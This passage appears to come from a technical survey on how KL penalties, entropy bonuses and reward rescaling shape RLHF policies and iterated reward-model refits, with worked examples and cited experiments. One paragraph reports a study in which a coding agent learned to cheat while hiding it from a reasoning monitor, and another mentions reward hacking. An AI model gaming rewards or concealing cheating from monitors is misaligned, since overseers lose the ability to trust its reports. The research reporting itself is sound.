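GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation s of the rewards in its group. Maximizing r/s minus β times the KL divergence is the same as maximizing r minus βs times the KL divergence. The penalty strength in the original reward units is therefore βs, which varies between prompts and changes as the policy does.

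Suppose half the answers in a group are A, with a reward of 0.001, and half are B, with a reward of 0. Then s is 0.0005, and rescaling reduces a nominal β of 0.05 to an effective 0.000025. If the reference policy uses A and B equally often, the best policy without rescaling would use A 50.5 percent of the time. With rescaling, the odds of it using A would be more than 10^17 to one.

The group's spread also shrinks as A becomes more common, which weakens the penalty further. In large groups, A's share p can settle only where

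√(p(1 − p)) ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1/β.

The size of A's lead cancels out. The left side never exceeds about 0.66, so if β is below about 1.5, the equation has no solution and training continues toward always using A. In groups of eight with β at 0.05, the policy does settle, but only at odds of more than 10^21 to one. If B led by 0.001 instead, the policy would move just as far toward B. Implementations often add a small constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes the response gradual only when s is not much larger than the constant.

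Ziegler and colleagues rescaled all the reward model's scores by a single factor, so that they had a variance of 1 over the reference policy's answers to all prompts. A near-tie on one prompt then remains a near-tie, and the smoothness bound applies to the rescaled scores. Rescaling can still amplify noise between refits. If a refit reduces the standard deviation before rescaling from 1 to 0.1, rescaling multiplies every remaining difference by 10.

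### Penalties that adjust during training

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold the KL divergence near a target updates β after each batch:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

Each step changes β by at most 2 percent, but the steps compound. A summarization run averaged about 200 batches per refit, enough for the controller to change β by a factor of about 50. Because the rewards helped determine β, the sensitivity 1/(2β) also depends on them.

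Ziegler and colleagues introduced the controller because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. The exact optimum for a given reward, reference and β is unique, so it has only one KL divergence. Unless the seeds also changed the reward model, some of those runs must have ended away from the optimum.

Recent systems use other controllers. *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, adjusts β between 0.001 and 100 according to the current error in the KL divergence, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. Even if β stayed at 0.001, the linear bound would be 500Δ, and a change in β would shift the policy further. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the penalty according to the sign of the average reward over a batch. The reward comes from the difference between a teacher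 model's log-probabilities and those of the teacher's own reference, so its scale differs between teachers and no single penalty strength suits them all.

Lambert reports that developers who still use a KL penalty have mostly returned to a small fixed β. A fixed β removes this problem, but the code may not compute the intended penalty.

### Gradients that penalize something else

Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers, because they cannot sum over all possible ones. Let w be the reference probability of a sampled answer divided by its probability under the policy. Two common estimates are

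k1 = −ln w and k3 = w − 1 − ln w.

Both estimates equal the KL divergence on average. The k3 estimate is never negative and usually varies less between samples. A developer can subtract either estimate from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that differentiating a correct estimate of the KL divergence can give the wrong gradient. The policy determines both the log-ratio of each answer and how often each answer enters the average, but differentiating the estimate on a sampled answer accounts only for the log-ratio. For k1, the resulting gradient averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, whatever β is.

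*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested both estimates in both positions on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models learning mathematics. The third column below gives the average effect when the policy makes a single choice.

| Estimate | Position | Penalty the gradient applies | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | KL(π ‖ π₀), as intended | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | None | Unstable |
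| k3 | Reward | KL(π ‖ π₀) − KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | KL(π₀ ‖ π) | Stable |

With k3 in the reward, the two divergences nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference. When the policy is farther away, the subtracted divergence grows without limit as the policy gives less probability to answers that the reference produces, so the penalty can push the policy even farther from the reference. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the high bias and variance of this gradient.

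GRPO popularized k3 in the loss. This reverses the direction of the KL divergence, and Tang and Munos show that for a single choice the best policy becomes

π(y) = β π₀(y)/(λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy can be far more sensitive than the one that the intended penalty produces. Suppose β is 0.05 and two answers, each with a reference probability of one in a million, have rewards of 0.5 while all the others have 0. The reversed penalty gives each of the two about 45 percent of the probability. If a refit lowers one of them by just 0.00001, their shares become about 89.5 and 0.5 percent. Under the intended penalty, each would have about 2 percent, and the refit would barely change that.

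The reversed penalty therefore loses an important property of the original bound, whose constant does not depend on the reference. Complete answers from a language model usually have tiny reference probabilities. Developers apply the k3 loss to individual tokens, whose probabilities are often much larger, so the example with whole answers overstates the effect. But Tang and Munos note that these token-level losses ignore how each token affects the divergence at later tokens. The gradient of these losses is not that of any standard divergence between complete answers, so neither formula gives an exact bound.

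The practical difference between using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient depends on how far the policy is from the reference. Tang and Munos found little difference when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β at 0.001. They suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the two directions of KL divergence to be similar. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models began much farther apart, and training with the k3 loss made little progress while the correct gradient did much better.

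Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward consistently gave better results than k3 in the loss. For Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions outside the training domain. When they trained on answers from older versions of the policy, none of the four combinations had the correct gradient, but both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss still stabilized training. A penalty can evidently help a network learn even when the penalty does not optimize the objective in the theorem.

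### Unfinished runs and starting points

Stopping training early can make a policy less sensitive to reward than the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy uses two styles, A and B, equally, each run starts from the reference, and training follows the exact gradient of the penalized objective. If A's reward exceeds B's by a small amount g, A's log-odds after t units of training are about gt/4, as long as t is well below 4/β, compared with g/β at the optimum. The policy from a short run is therefore about as sensitive to reward as an optimal policy with penalty strength 4/t, which is larger than β.

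This restraint depends on where each run starts. If a developer continues training from the previous policy and stops early again, the resulting policy depends on earlier rewards as well as the current one. Two policies can then differ even if their latest reward, reference and β are the same.

Chance also matters, because a training run learns about an answer's reward only by sampling that answer or a similar one. A run that finds the one-in-a-million answer from the earlier example may move toward using it half the time, while another run with the same reward may never find it. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, a policy too weak to produce an exploit cannot learn to use it. The review cites a case in which Llama-3.1-8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it. If one model does not respond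 to a reward, that is therefore weak evidence that another will not.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the starting model by training two models on identical answers with identical random rewards. One changed more than the other. Unlike a bound on the exact optimum, a bound on the trained policy would have to account for the training path.

### Entropy bonuses and entropy collapse

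Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves an upper limit on how much reward a policy loses when training nearly converges with an entropy bonus. One term in the limit is

β × (ln(number of possible answers) − ln(number of optimal answers)).

In the earlier example of 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this term is about 1,082β if one answer is optimal and still about 1,075β if 1,000 are. To keep the term below 0.1, β would have to be less than 0.0001, and the linear bound on the policy's response would then exceed 5,000Δ.

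Shen also tested an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. In a language model trained with GRPO, a constant bonus kept entropy steady at first, but after about 200 steps entropy fluctuated sharply and performance leveled off. Shen's remedy measures entropy only over the most likely tokens and adjusts the strength of the bonus during training. The remedy improved results on mathematics, but the fixed-bonus theorem does not cover it, because both the set of tokens and the strength of the bonus change.

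Without a bonus, training often causes *entropy collapse*, in which the policy concentrates on very few answers. Cui and colleagues (2025), cited by Shen, observed that entropy fell quickly as performance rose and performance stopped improving once entropy had collapsed. Changing the size of the entropy bonus did not affect their validation accuracy in some mathematics tasks. Shen proves that, for a policy with a separate adjustable score for each token in each context, the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. A collapsed policy therefore learns slowly, even if much better answers exist.

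A collapsed policy can look stable in a short test and change abruptly later. Suppose a policy uses A 99.99 percent of the time, and a refit then puts B ahead by one point. With exact gradients, no penalty and one adjustable score for A's log-odds, A's share takes about 9,900 units of training to fall to 99 percent, then only about 220 more to fall to 1 percent. A developer who trained for 1,000 units after the refit would see almost no response.

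### Small changes to the reward

Xu tested how a trained model responds to a change in reward, using a 72-billion-parameter model that processes text and images. Separate reward models scored its answers to safety, human-values and general prompts. Two training runs with the same data but slightly different safety reward models produced substantially different results on several safety and human-values benchmarks. A third run used the same reward models as the first but left out about 200 ambiguous prompts, and its results also differed substantially from the first run's.

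These results are consistent with high sensitivity but do not measure it. Xu does not quantify the "slight" reward change or report runs with different random seeds. Xu also acknowledges that sampling noise causes variation between runs, which may partly explain the benchmark differences. The runs combined rewards rescaled within groups, k3 in the loss and a β of 0.001. Even if the smoothness bound applied, a change of 0.002 in the scores at that β could be enough for the linear bound to allow any shift in the policy.

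Xu also discusses experiments by other researchers, but the reward changes in them were not clearly small. Baker and colleagues penalized a coding agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent learned to cheat without revealing it there. Xu interprets this as an abrupt shift between strategies but notes that the size of the reward change is unknown. Aggarwal and Welleck subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which an answer missed a requested length. The penalty for missing by 1,000 tokens was therefore 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

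A better test would change the scores by a known amount, repeat each run with several seeds and compare the resulting change in behavior with the variation between seeds. Repeating this at several values of β would show whether the change in behavior shrinks as 1/β, as the formula for small changes predicts.

### Random rewards

Some models improve even when trained with rewards that carry no information about whether an answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The share of answers in which the model wrote code as part of its reasoning, without running it, also rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

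If rewards are independent of the answer, every answer has the same expected reward. The exact optimum under a fixed KL penalty is therefore the reference policy, while all policies are equally optimal without a penalty. Neither case predicts a systematic move toward code.

The size of the shift suggests how large the training error can be. The share of answers without code fell from 35 percent to under 10 percent, so the log-probability of some answers must have fallen by at least 1.25. If a run with a fixed KL penalty moved this far from its reference under random rewards, η would be at least 1.25, and the bound for approximate optima would be at least 0.85. The trained policy would then be far from the optimum but not necessarily sensitive to reward, because the same drift might occur under many different rewards.

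Shao and colleagues attribute the change to clipping, which can amplify behavior that is already common. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, a token that starts at 90 percent cannot reach its upper limit of 108 percent, but it can fall below its lower limit of 72 percent. Clipping therefore restricts decreases for such a token more than increases, so random updates may not cancel out.

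Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized parts of MATH-500. Given 60 percent of each problem, the model could reconstruct 54.6 percent of the benchmark, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards activate memorized answers. Proponents of a third explanation attribute the gains mainly to the strength of the starting model. They argue that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

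*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that, under random rewards, clipped training mainly changes the policy's entropy. It also warns that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to prompt format, which can substantially change the baseline. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping rules and models. The large gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 test, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Random-reward training is therefore a useful control for sensitivity experiments, since it shows how much behavior can change when the reward carries no useful information.

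### Staying near the start without a penalty

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning by itself limits, to some extent, how far a policy moves from its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that when many policies solve a new task, training on the policy's own answers favors those with a low KL divergence from the starting policy. Lambert reports that the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much models forgot their earlier abilities. Training on the policy's own answers explained the advantage over supervised training, and lowering the probability of bad answers made no noticeable difference.

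For example, suppose 25 percent of the starting policy's answers are correct, and a developer keeps only those and trains the policy to reproduce them in the same proportions. The new policy is always correct, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is ln 4 (about 1.39), the lowest possible for a policy that is always correct. By contrast, supervised training on someone else's correct answers can move the policy toward answers it would rarely have given.

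Lambert also shows a GRPO run of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model without a KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million training episodes, the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing uncontrollably, so removing the penalty need not cause unlimited drift.

But a tendency to stay near the starting policy does not bound the response to reward. If the starting policy uses styles A and B equally, a policy that always uses A and a policy that always uses B each have a KL divergence of only 0.69 from it. Both are closer to the start than the policy in the previous example, yet the total variation distance between them is 1. A tiny change in reward that reverses which style scores higher can still determine which of the two policies training approaches.

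## When a smooth response makes refitting converge

A fixed KL penalty or entropy bonus limits how far the policy moves when the scores change. Whether the refit loop converges also depends on how far the scores move when the policy changes. Multiplying these two sensitivities gives a penalty strength above which the loop must converge.

### Multiplying the constants

Take two policies that are a total variation distance of d apart, and refit the reward model to the answers of each. Suppose that no answer's score differs between the two refits by more than Kd. The number K, measured in points, describes how strongly the raters and the reward model together react to a change of policy. If the developer then trains a policy to the exact optimum on each refitted reward model, with the same β and reference, the smoothness bound puts the two new policies at most Kd/(2β) apart. The loop gain is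 therefore at most

K/(2β),

and if β is above K/2, the loop converges to a unique stable policy from any start. With many prompts, d is the largest distance on any single prompt. This is essentially the condition of Perdomo and colleagues, followed from policy to policy instead of from reward model to reward model.

With a linear reward model, K has an explicit upper bound. The bound assumes that the raters' standards stay fixed and that each refit uses only new comparisons, with enough of them that sampling error is negligible. Both answers in a comparison come from the policy, so a change of d in the policy changes the distribution of pairs by at most 2d. If each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, each comparison contributes a gradient of length at most 2. Two such gradients differ by at most 4, so the average gradient shifts by at most 8d. If the average loss has curvature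 μ, the weights move by at most 8d/μ, and every score changes by at most the same amount. K is then at most 8/μ, and any β above 4/μ makes the loop converge.

The guarantee is valid but often useless, because it can require a β so large that the reward barely affects the policy. Suppose the weight vector has length at most 1, and the squared difference between compared answers averages 0.1 along the feature direction that the data covers least. The curvature could then be as low as 0.0105, and β would have to exceed 381. Since the scores span at most 2 points, the reward could change the odds between two answers by only about half a percent.

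The curvature must also hold for every policy that the loop deploys, including those that rarely produce some kinds of answer. A strong KL penalty helps by limiting how rare any answer can become. If the scores span at most 2 points, no answer's probability can fall below exp(−2/β) times its reference probability, and no pair's can fall below exp(−4/β) times its reference probability. At β = 4, every kind of comparison therefore keeps at least 37 percent of its frequency under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the lower bound is only about 4 parts in 10^18.

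K can be far smaller than this worst case. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model can represent their scores exactly, a refit with unlimited data recovers the same score differences from any policy that covers all the answers. K is then effectively zero, and the loop settles after one refit at any β.

A positive K can come from a reward model that is too simple. Suppose raters like added detail up to a point, but the reward model has only one weight for length. Refitting to short answers gives a positive weight, so the next policy writes longer answers. Once the answers are very long, refitting gives a negative weight, and the next policy writes shorter ones. K is also positive if the raters change, for example by tiring of a style.

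Random errors in the labels or in training keep a real loop from settling exactly on the stable policy. If they shift the policy by up to e in each turn, the loop ends up within e/(1 − gain) of the stable policy. This limit is 2e for a gain of 0.5 and 20e for a gain of 0.95, so a developer would want a gain well below 1.

### Solving the two-style loop

In the two-style example, each refit lowers a style's score by k times its share. When A's share rises by d, A's score falls by kd and B's rises by the same amount, so K equals k. The loop must settle if β is above k/2.

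With a reference policy that uses both styles equally, the loop has a simple exact formula. Let x be A's share minus B's. A's refitted lead is −kx, and the best policy for that lead has

new x = −tanh(kx/(2β)).

The size of tanh(z) is less than the size of z unless z is zero. If k/(2β) is at most 1, each turn therefore brings x closer to zero from any start. If k/(2β) is above 1, a small x grows and changes sign every turn until |x| = tanh(k|x|/(2β)). The loop then alternates between two policies forever.

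With k = 1 and a first policy that uses A 60 percent of the time, the next four policies use A 45, 52, 49 and 51 percent of the time when β = 1, and 31, 82, 7 and 97 percent of the time when β = 0.25.

| β (with k = 1) | Loop gain near the even split | A's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Settles at 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Settles at 50%, but very slowly |
| 0.45 | 1.11 | Alternates between 76% and 24% |
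| 0.25 | 2 | Alternates between 98% and 2% |
| 0.1 | 5 | Alternates between 99.995% and 0.005% |

At the threshold, β = 0.5, A's share is still about 5 percentage points from an even split after 100 refits. At β = 0.45, only 10 percent lower, A's share swings across half its possible range. A smooth response to reward is therefore not enough for convergence. The policy at β = 0.25 has a finite Lipschitz constant but ends up behaving much like the pure maximizer.

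A loop can also settle when β is below the threshold, because a concentrated policy reacts less to changes in reward. For example, if the reference policy chooses A 99.9 percent of the time and β is 0.25, the loop settles at about 96 percent A, where the gain is only about 0.3.

If raters instead come to like whatever they see often, each style's score rises by k times its share. The threshold is again k/2, but below it the loop fails differently, by settling on one of two lopsided policies. With k = 1 and β = 0.25, a small initial majority for either style grows to 98 percent. Repeating the loop from a single starting point would not reveal that the result depends on the initial majority.

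### Mean-field games

The closest published theory is about *mean-field games*, which model a very large number of identical agents, such as drivers choosing routes, where each agent's reward depends on how the whole population is distributed. In an equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to the distribution that arises when everyone uses that policy. A standard way to look for an equilibrium is to start from some distribution, compute an agent's best policy, work out the distribution that results when everyone adopts it, and repeat. This is a refit loop with the population in place of the raters and the reward model, and an equilibrium is a stable policy.

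Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study games with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps. They prove that if agents choose exact best responses by a fixed rule, the map from one distribution to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz. A rule that always picks one best action, or splits evenly among tied ones, can produce only finitely many policies, so as the distribution changes gradually, the resulting policy either stays the same or jumps. Their opening example closely resembles the two-style loop. Agents go left or right, and each is penalized in proportion to the number who went the same way. Under exact best responses, any uneven start makes the whole population alternate between left and right.

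They restore convergence with a KL penalty toward a reference policy that gives every action a positive probability. Let n be the number of actions, and let q_max and q_min be the largest and smallest probabilities in the reference. If K is the most that any action's long-run value can change per unit of change in the policy, their theorem guarantees convergence when

β > n(n − 1) K (q_max/q_min)² / 2.

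The smoothness bound gives a much lower threshold for the same loop, β > K/2, because its constant doesn't depend on the number of actions or the reference policy.

| Actions | Reference policy | Threshold of Cui and Koeppl | Direct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Even | K | K/2 |
| 2 | 99% and 1% | 9,801K | K/2 |
| 10 | Even | 45K | K/2 |
| 1,000 | Even | 499,500K | K/2 |

Since a language model has so many possible answers, no practical penalty could guarantee convergence under the older formula, even if K were small.

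Cui and Koeppl also prove that, as β approaches zero, the stable policies of the penalized game become approximate equilibria of the original one. A developer therefore wants the smallest β at which the loop still converges, but the theory doesn't guarantee that this β is small enough to give a good approximation.

#### Experiments with mean-field games

In Cui and Koeppl's left-right experiment, the penalty per person is twice as large for going right as for going left. They calculate that convergence is guaranteed when β is above 1, but the loop converged in practice from about 0.7 upward. The span version of the smoothness bound gives a threshold closer to the observed one. Moving a share d of the population from right to left lowers the value of left by d and raises the value of right by 2d. The span of this change is 3d, so the loop gain is at most 3/(4β), which is below 1 when β is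 above 0.75.

A more complex game models an epidemic over 50 steps. Healthy agents either keep their distance, which lowers their reward, or go out and risk infection. With exact best responses, the loop never settled. With β at 0.07, it settled on a plausible pattern. Agents kept their distance until infections fell to a level where going out was equally attractive, and they stopped distancing at the very end, when infection no longer mattered. As β fell further, the loop took longer to settle, and once β was low enough, it entered a repeating cycle.

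Cui and Koeppl judged the policies by their *exploitability*, the amount a single agent could gain by switching to its best response. In the epidemic game, the lowest average exploitability with a fixed uniform reference was about 0.281. Replacing the reference with the latest policy after every 100 turns, and raising β each time, reduced it to about 0.068. This method repeats the whole loop many times, and because the reference moves, the policy's total movement no longer has a fixed limit.

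When a neural network estimated the action values, the loop needed a higher β to converge than with exact calculation. In a game where taxis choose between two regions, the policy kept switching between regions, and regularization did not improve the results. Cui and Koeppl blame the uniform reference. Most situations in the game require one specific action, so a policy close to uniform performs extremely badly, and they found no β at which the loop both converged and performed well.

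They also tested *fictitious play*, which averages over past turns instead of using only the latest one. Averaging only the population distributions failed under exact best responses because the policy still jumped between actions. Once they added entropy regularization, the same averaging worked in the left-right and epidemic games.

Pooling comparisons from all turns, as Wolf and colleagues did, has a similar effect on the refit loop. Suppose each turn in the two-style example contributes the same amount of data, so the refitted scores depend on A's average share so far. With k = 1 and β = 0.25, the first four policies use A 60, 31, 59 and 50 percent of the time, and the loop has practically settled. With only the latest data, A's share alternates between 98 and 2 percent. A pure maximizer would keep switching completely between the styles even with pooled data. Pooling and a smooth response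 together can therefore make the loop converge when neither would alone. However, a reward model fitted to a long history is also slow to reflect real changes in raters' standards.

#### Effects that bypass the policy

Akbaş and colleagues extend the theory to games that run forever and reward agents by their long-run average. Here the population's distribution changes the agents' rewards and also how they move between states. Let T be the sensitivity of those movements to the population and to the agents' actions, and R the sensitivity of the rewards. Let ω be the part of the probability of the next state that stays the same whatever the current state, action or population. They prove that the loop gain is at most

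T + 1 − ω + TC/(2β), where C = (2R/ω)(1 + T/ω).

Only the last term depends on β, because only that term involves the policy. The first term is the population's direct effect on the agents' movements, and 1 − ω reflects how much of the old distribution persists from one turn to the next. If T is at least ω, no β, however large, brings the bound below 1. An RLHF loop could have similar effects. For example, if raters' standards drift with what they read elsewhere, and other developers' models copy this one, a penalty on the policy limits only part of the feedback.

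They illustrate the theorem with a network in which users choose between an expensive, stable route and a cheap one that is more sensitive to congestion. T is 0.20, R is 1 and ω is 0.68, so the loop must converge when β is above 0.793. At β = 2, the bound on the gain is 0.71, and the loop converged in 20 turns. As β goes to infinity, the bound falls only to 0.52.

Akbaş and colleagues then replaced the exact calculations with estimates from simulated samples. The summed error in the population's distribution at first fell as it had in the exact loop, then leveled off at about 0.04 with 100 samples for each state and action at each stage of a turn, and at about 0.004 with 10,000. When they increased the number of samples from turn to turn, the error did not level off. These results agree with the estimate e/(1 − gain) above, in which chance errors persist but stay bounded when the gain is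 below 1.

### Environments that react to a policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* is closer to RLHF in one respect because it studies a single learner that retrains as its environment reacts. The learner observes the rewards and state transitions that result from its current policy, finds the best policy for them, deploys it and repeats. The paper describes a policy by its *occupancy*, the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The learner subtracts β/2 times the sum of the squared occupancies from its reward.

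Let S be the number of states, and let ε_r and ε_p be the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions to the occupancy. The main theorem guarantees convergence to a stable policy when

β > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

This threshold is very large even for a small environment with low sensitivity. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and zero transition sensitivity, β must exceed about 76,000. If the transition sensitivity is also 0.01, β must exceed about 2 million. Much of this comes from the fourth power, which contributes a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.9.

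The theorem's threshold for β is large partly because of how the theorem is proved. With one state and no future rewards, the theorem requires β to be above 24ε_r. The two-style loop is such a case, with ε_r equal to k. Under this quadratic penalty, the loop's gain is exactly k/β until one style takes over completely, so any β above k is enough, and the theorem's threshold is 24 times higher than necessary.

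#### The gridworld runs

The paper's experiments use a grid in which one agent, the learner, steers a shared actor toward a goal. Other agents can override its moves for a small penalty. Ordinary squares carry a penalty of 0.01, and hazardous ones 0.5. After each retraining, the other agents compute the value of intervening, then respond according to a softmax of those values. A sharpness setting, the inverse of a temperature, controls how abruptly they switch.

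With β = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded gradually, but failed when their response had a sharpness of 200. With the sharpness fixed at 10, retraining converged only when β was large enough, and a larger β made it converge faster. Convergence therefore depends on how smoothly both the learner and the other agents respond. A smooth learner can still fail to settle if the other agents' response is almost a cutoff, just as a smooth policy can if raters abruptly turn against a style. In practice, a β of 1 can be enough, which is far below what the theorem tends to require at the same discount factor of 0.9.

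In other experiments, the learner took only one gradient step after each change in its environment. It converged when the steps were small, fastest when their size was near 1/β, and diverged when they were large. When the learner had only a limited number of sampled runs from each new environment, it ended up near the stable policy, and closer to it as the number of runs grew.

#### How the quadratic penalty differs from a KL penalty

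These results do not carry over directly to a KL penalty. The quadratic penalty has no reference policy and favors spreading occupancy evenly over states and actions. Its strength also depends on how often the policy visits each state. If a state has total occupancy w, its reward scales with w but its penalty scales with w², so the effective penalty strength for the choice in that state is βw. With β = 1 and w = 0.001, a reward lead of 0.001 is enough to make the learner always choose the better of two actions. A KL penalty at every step applies the same β in every state, however rarely the policy visits it.

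*Performative Reinforcement Learning* states that its results extend easily to any strongly convex regularizer, but it also states that the last step of the proof relies on the quadratic form. A developer who uses a KL penalty can avoid this reliance when the reward model scores only whole answers, because the threshold K/2 then applies with no factor for states or future steps.

### Stable policies that are not good

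Convergence guarantees only that the policy is the best response to the reward model it produces. Another policy may do better when each is judged by the rewards that result from deploying it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* calls a policy that does best in this comparison *performatively optimal*.

The paper gives an example with two actions. If the learner uses A with probability θ, A earns 1/2 − bθ and B earns 1/2 + bθ, where b is a small positive number, so using A occasionally raises the reward for B. The policy that never uses A is stable, since both actions then earn 1/2 and switching gains nothing. But a policy that uses A a quarter of the time earns more on average, 1/2 + b/8. Retraining cannot keep the learner there without a penalty, because B earns more than A at θ = 1/4 and the learner drops A altogether. Retraining treats the current rewards as fixed, so it does not account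 for how using A raises the reward for B.

A penalty changes which policy is stable, which sometimes helps by luck. With b = 0.2, an even reference and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the stable policy uses A about 26 percent of the time, which is nearly ideal. A much stronger penalty would push the share toward 50 percent, where the average reward falls back to 1/2. The best β depends on b, which the developer does not know in advance.

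*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives a starker case. Its simulated environment has five states and four actions, and the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy gives it. Always taking the same action in a state therefore earns 1 per step, while choosing evenly among the four earns 0.25. With an entropy bonus of β = 0.5, retraining began at the uniform policy and was still there after about 400 turns. All four actions earn the same reward under that policy, so no other policy scored higher against those rewards.

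The run also started at the uniform policy, so it does not show that retraining would reach this policy from elsewhere. A simpler problem with one state and one decision shows that it can. If two policies are a distance d apart, the span of the difference in rewards is at most 2d, and with β at 0.5 the next two policies are at most tanh(d) apart. This is always less than d, so the entropy bonus guarantees that the loop converges to the uniform policy from every start, even though that policy has the lowest average reward.

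Chen and Huang instead estimate how the deployed policy's total value changes when they alter the policy slightly and let the environment react. Their method updates the policy using these estimates, and in the simulation it did better than retraining, whether or not the entropy bonus was counted. They prove that it reaches a performatively optimal policy when regularization is strong enough relative to the environment's reactions, a condition similar to the one that makes retraining converge. But the method needs many trial deployments. Each update in the simulation used 1,000 random directions and evaluated two policies for each. In RLHF, each evaluation could require new human comparisons and a refit.

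*Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with a suitable β, the stable policy's loss compared with the optimal policy approaches zero as the environment's sensitivity parameters, ε_r and ε_p, approach zero. A low K therefore lets a developer use a weaker penalty and also makes the stable policy better.

### Iterated RLHF with language models

Wolf and colleagues tested the loop on language models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the raters. In each turn, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

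The penalty was too weak to guarantee convergence, so if these loops settled, it was not because of the penalty alone. β = 0.0001 exceeds the threshold K/2 only if K is below 0.0002, which means that even a complete change of policy could not move any score by more than 0.0002 points. Some policies reached a KL divergence of 200 from the starting model, where the penalty was only 0.02 points.

Refitting nevertheless improved the results. In the first turn, the simulated rater's score collapsed to negative values once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth turn, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergences, for every tested way of combining the data. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all turns, helped less. Pooling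 also gives the reward model more data, so its advantage may not come from the damping effect in the two-style example.

Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far should also soften the effect of each new refit. This did no better than using the latest model alone when the reward models had 70 million parameters, but with larger ones, it had nearly matched pooling by the fourth turn.

The results depended heavily on where each turn started. When the researchers continued training from the latest policy instead of restarting, the policy over-optimized again in the second turn and did not recover. Its average score from the simulated rater stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth turns, which they attribute to falling entropy. Starting each turn from a blend of the previous starting parameters and the newly trained ones produced steady improvement, but runs that had badly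 over-optimized did not recover. If each turn reached the exact optimum for a fixed reference, the starting point would make no difference. In the blended runs, the penalty's reference moved with the starting point, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

None of these results measures convergence. Wolf and colleagues tracked average scores and the divergence from the starting model, and both can level off while the policy keeps changing. In the two-style loop at β = 0.25, the policy alternates between 98 percent A and 98 percent B, but its KL divergence from the even reference is the same in every turn. A simulated rater that liked both styles equally would also give the same average score in every turn. The mismatch between the learned scores and the simulated rater's also kept growing at high divergences in all four turns, even as the averages drew closer.

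The simulated rater may make the loop look more stable than it would be with people. Its standards never change, so K can come only from the reward model's errors and from chance. Human raters who tire of a style or grow used to it would add to K.

A developer could estimate the loop gain from such an experiment by comparing successive policies. Suppose the share of answers with a certain feature rises by 10 percentage points from the first policy to the second, then falls by 5 from the second to the third. The gain for that feature is about 0.5, if both changes are much larger than the variation between random seeds. Starting the loop from different policies would show whether it can settle in more than one place.

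## What the smoothness costs in optimization power

A developer can make the policy respond as smoothly as needed by raising β, but a higher β also keeps the policy closer to the reference, so it earns less reward. The upper limit on this loss depends on how far the best policy is from the reference, so a smooth response sacrifices little reward on some tasks and a great deal on others.

### A limit on the lost reward

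The *best policy* here is the one with the highest average reward, ignoring the penalty. Its KL divergence from the reference is D, and if several policies tie, the best policy is the one with the smallest D. It gives only the highest-scoring answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference, so D = ln(1/q), where q is the total probability of those answers under the reference. For example, D is 10 if the reference gives a top-scoring answer about once in 22,000 tries. Making those answers ten times rarer adds 2.3 to D.

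The penalized optimum π\* has the highest objective of any policy, so

(average reward under π\*) − β KL(π\* ‖ π₀) ≥ (average reward under the best policy) − βD.

Rearranging gives

lost reward ≤ βD − β KL(π\* ‖ π₀) ≤ βD.

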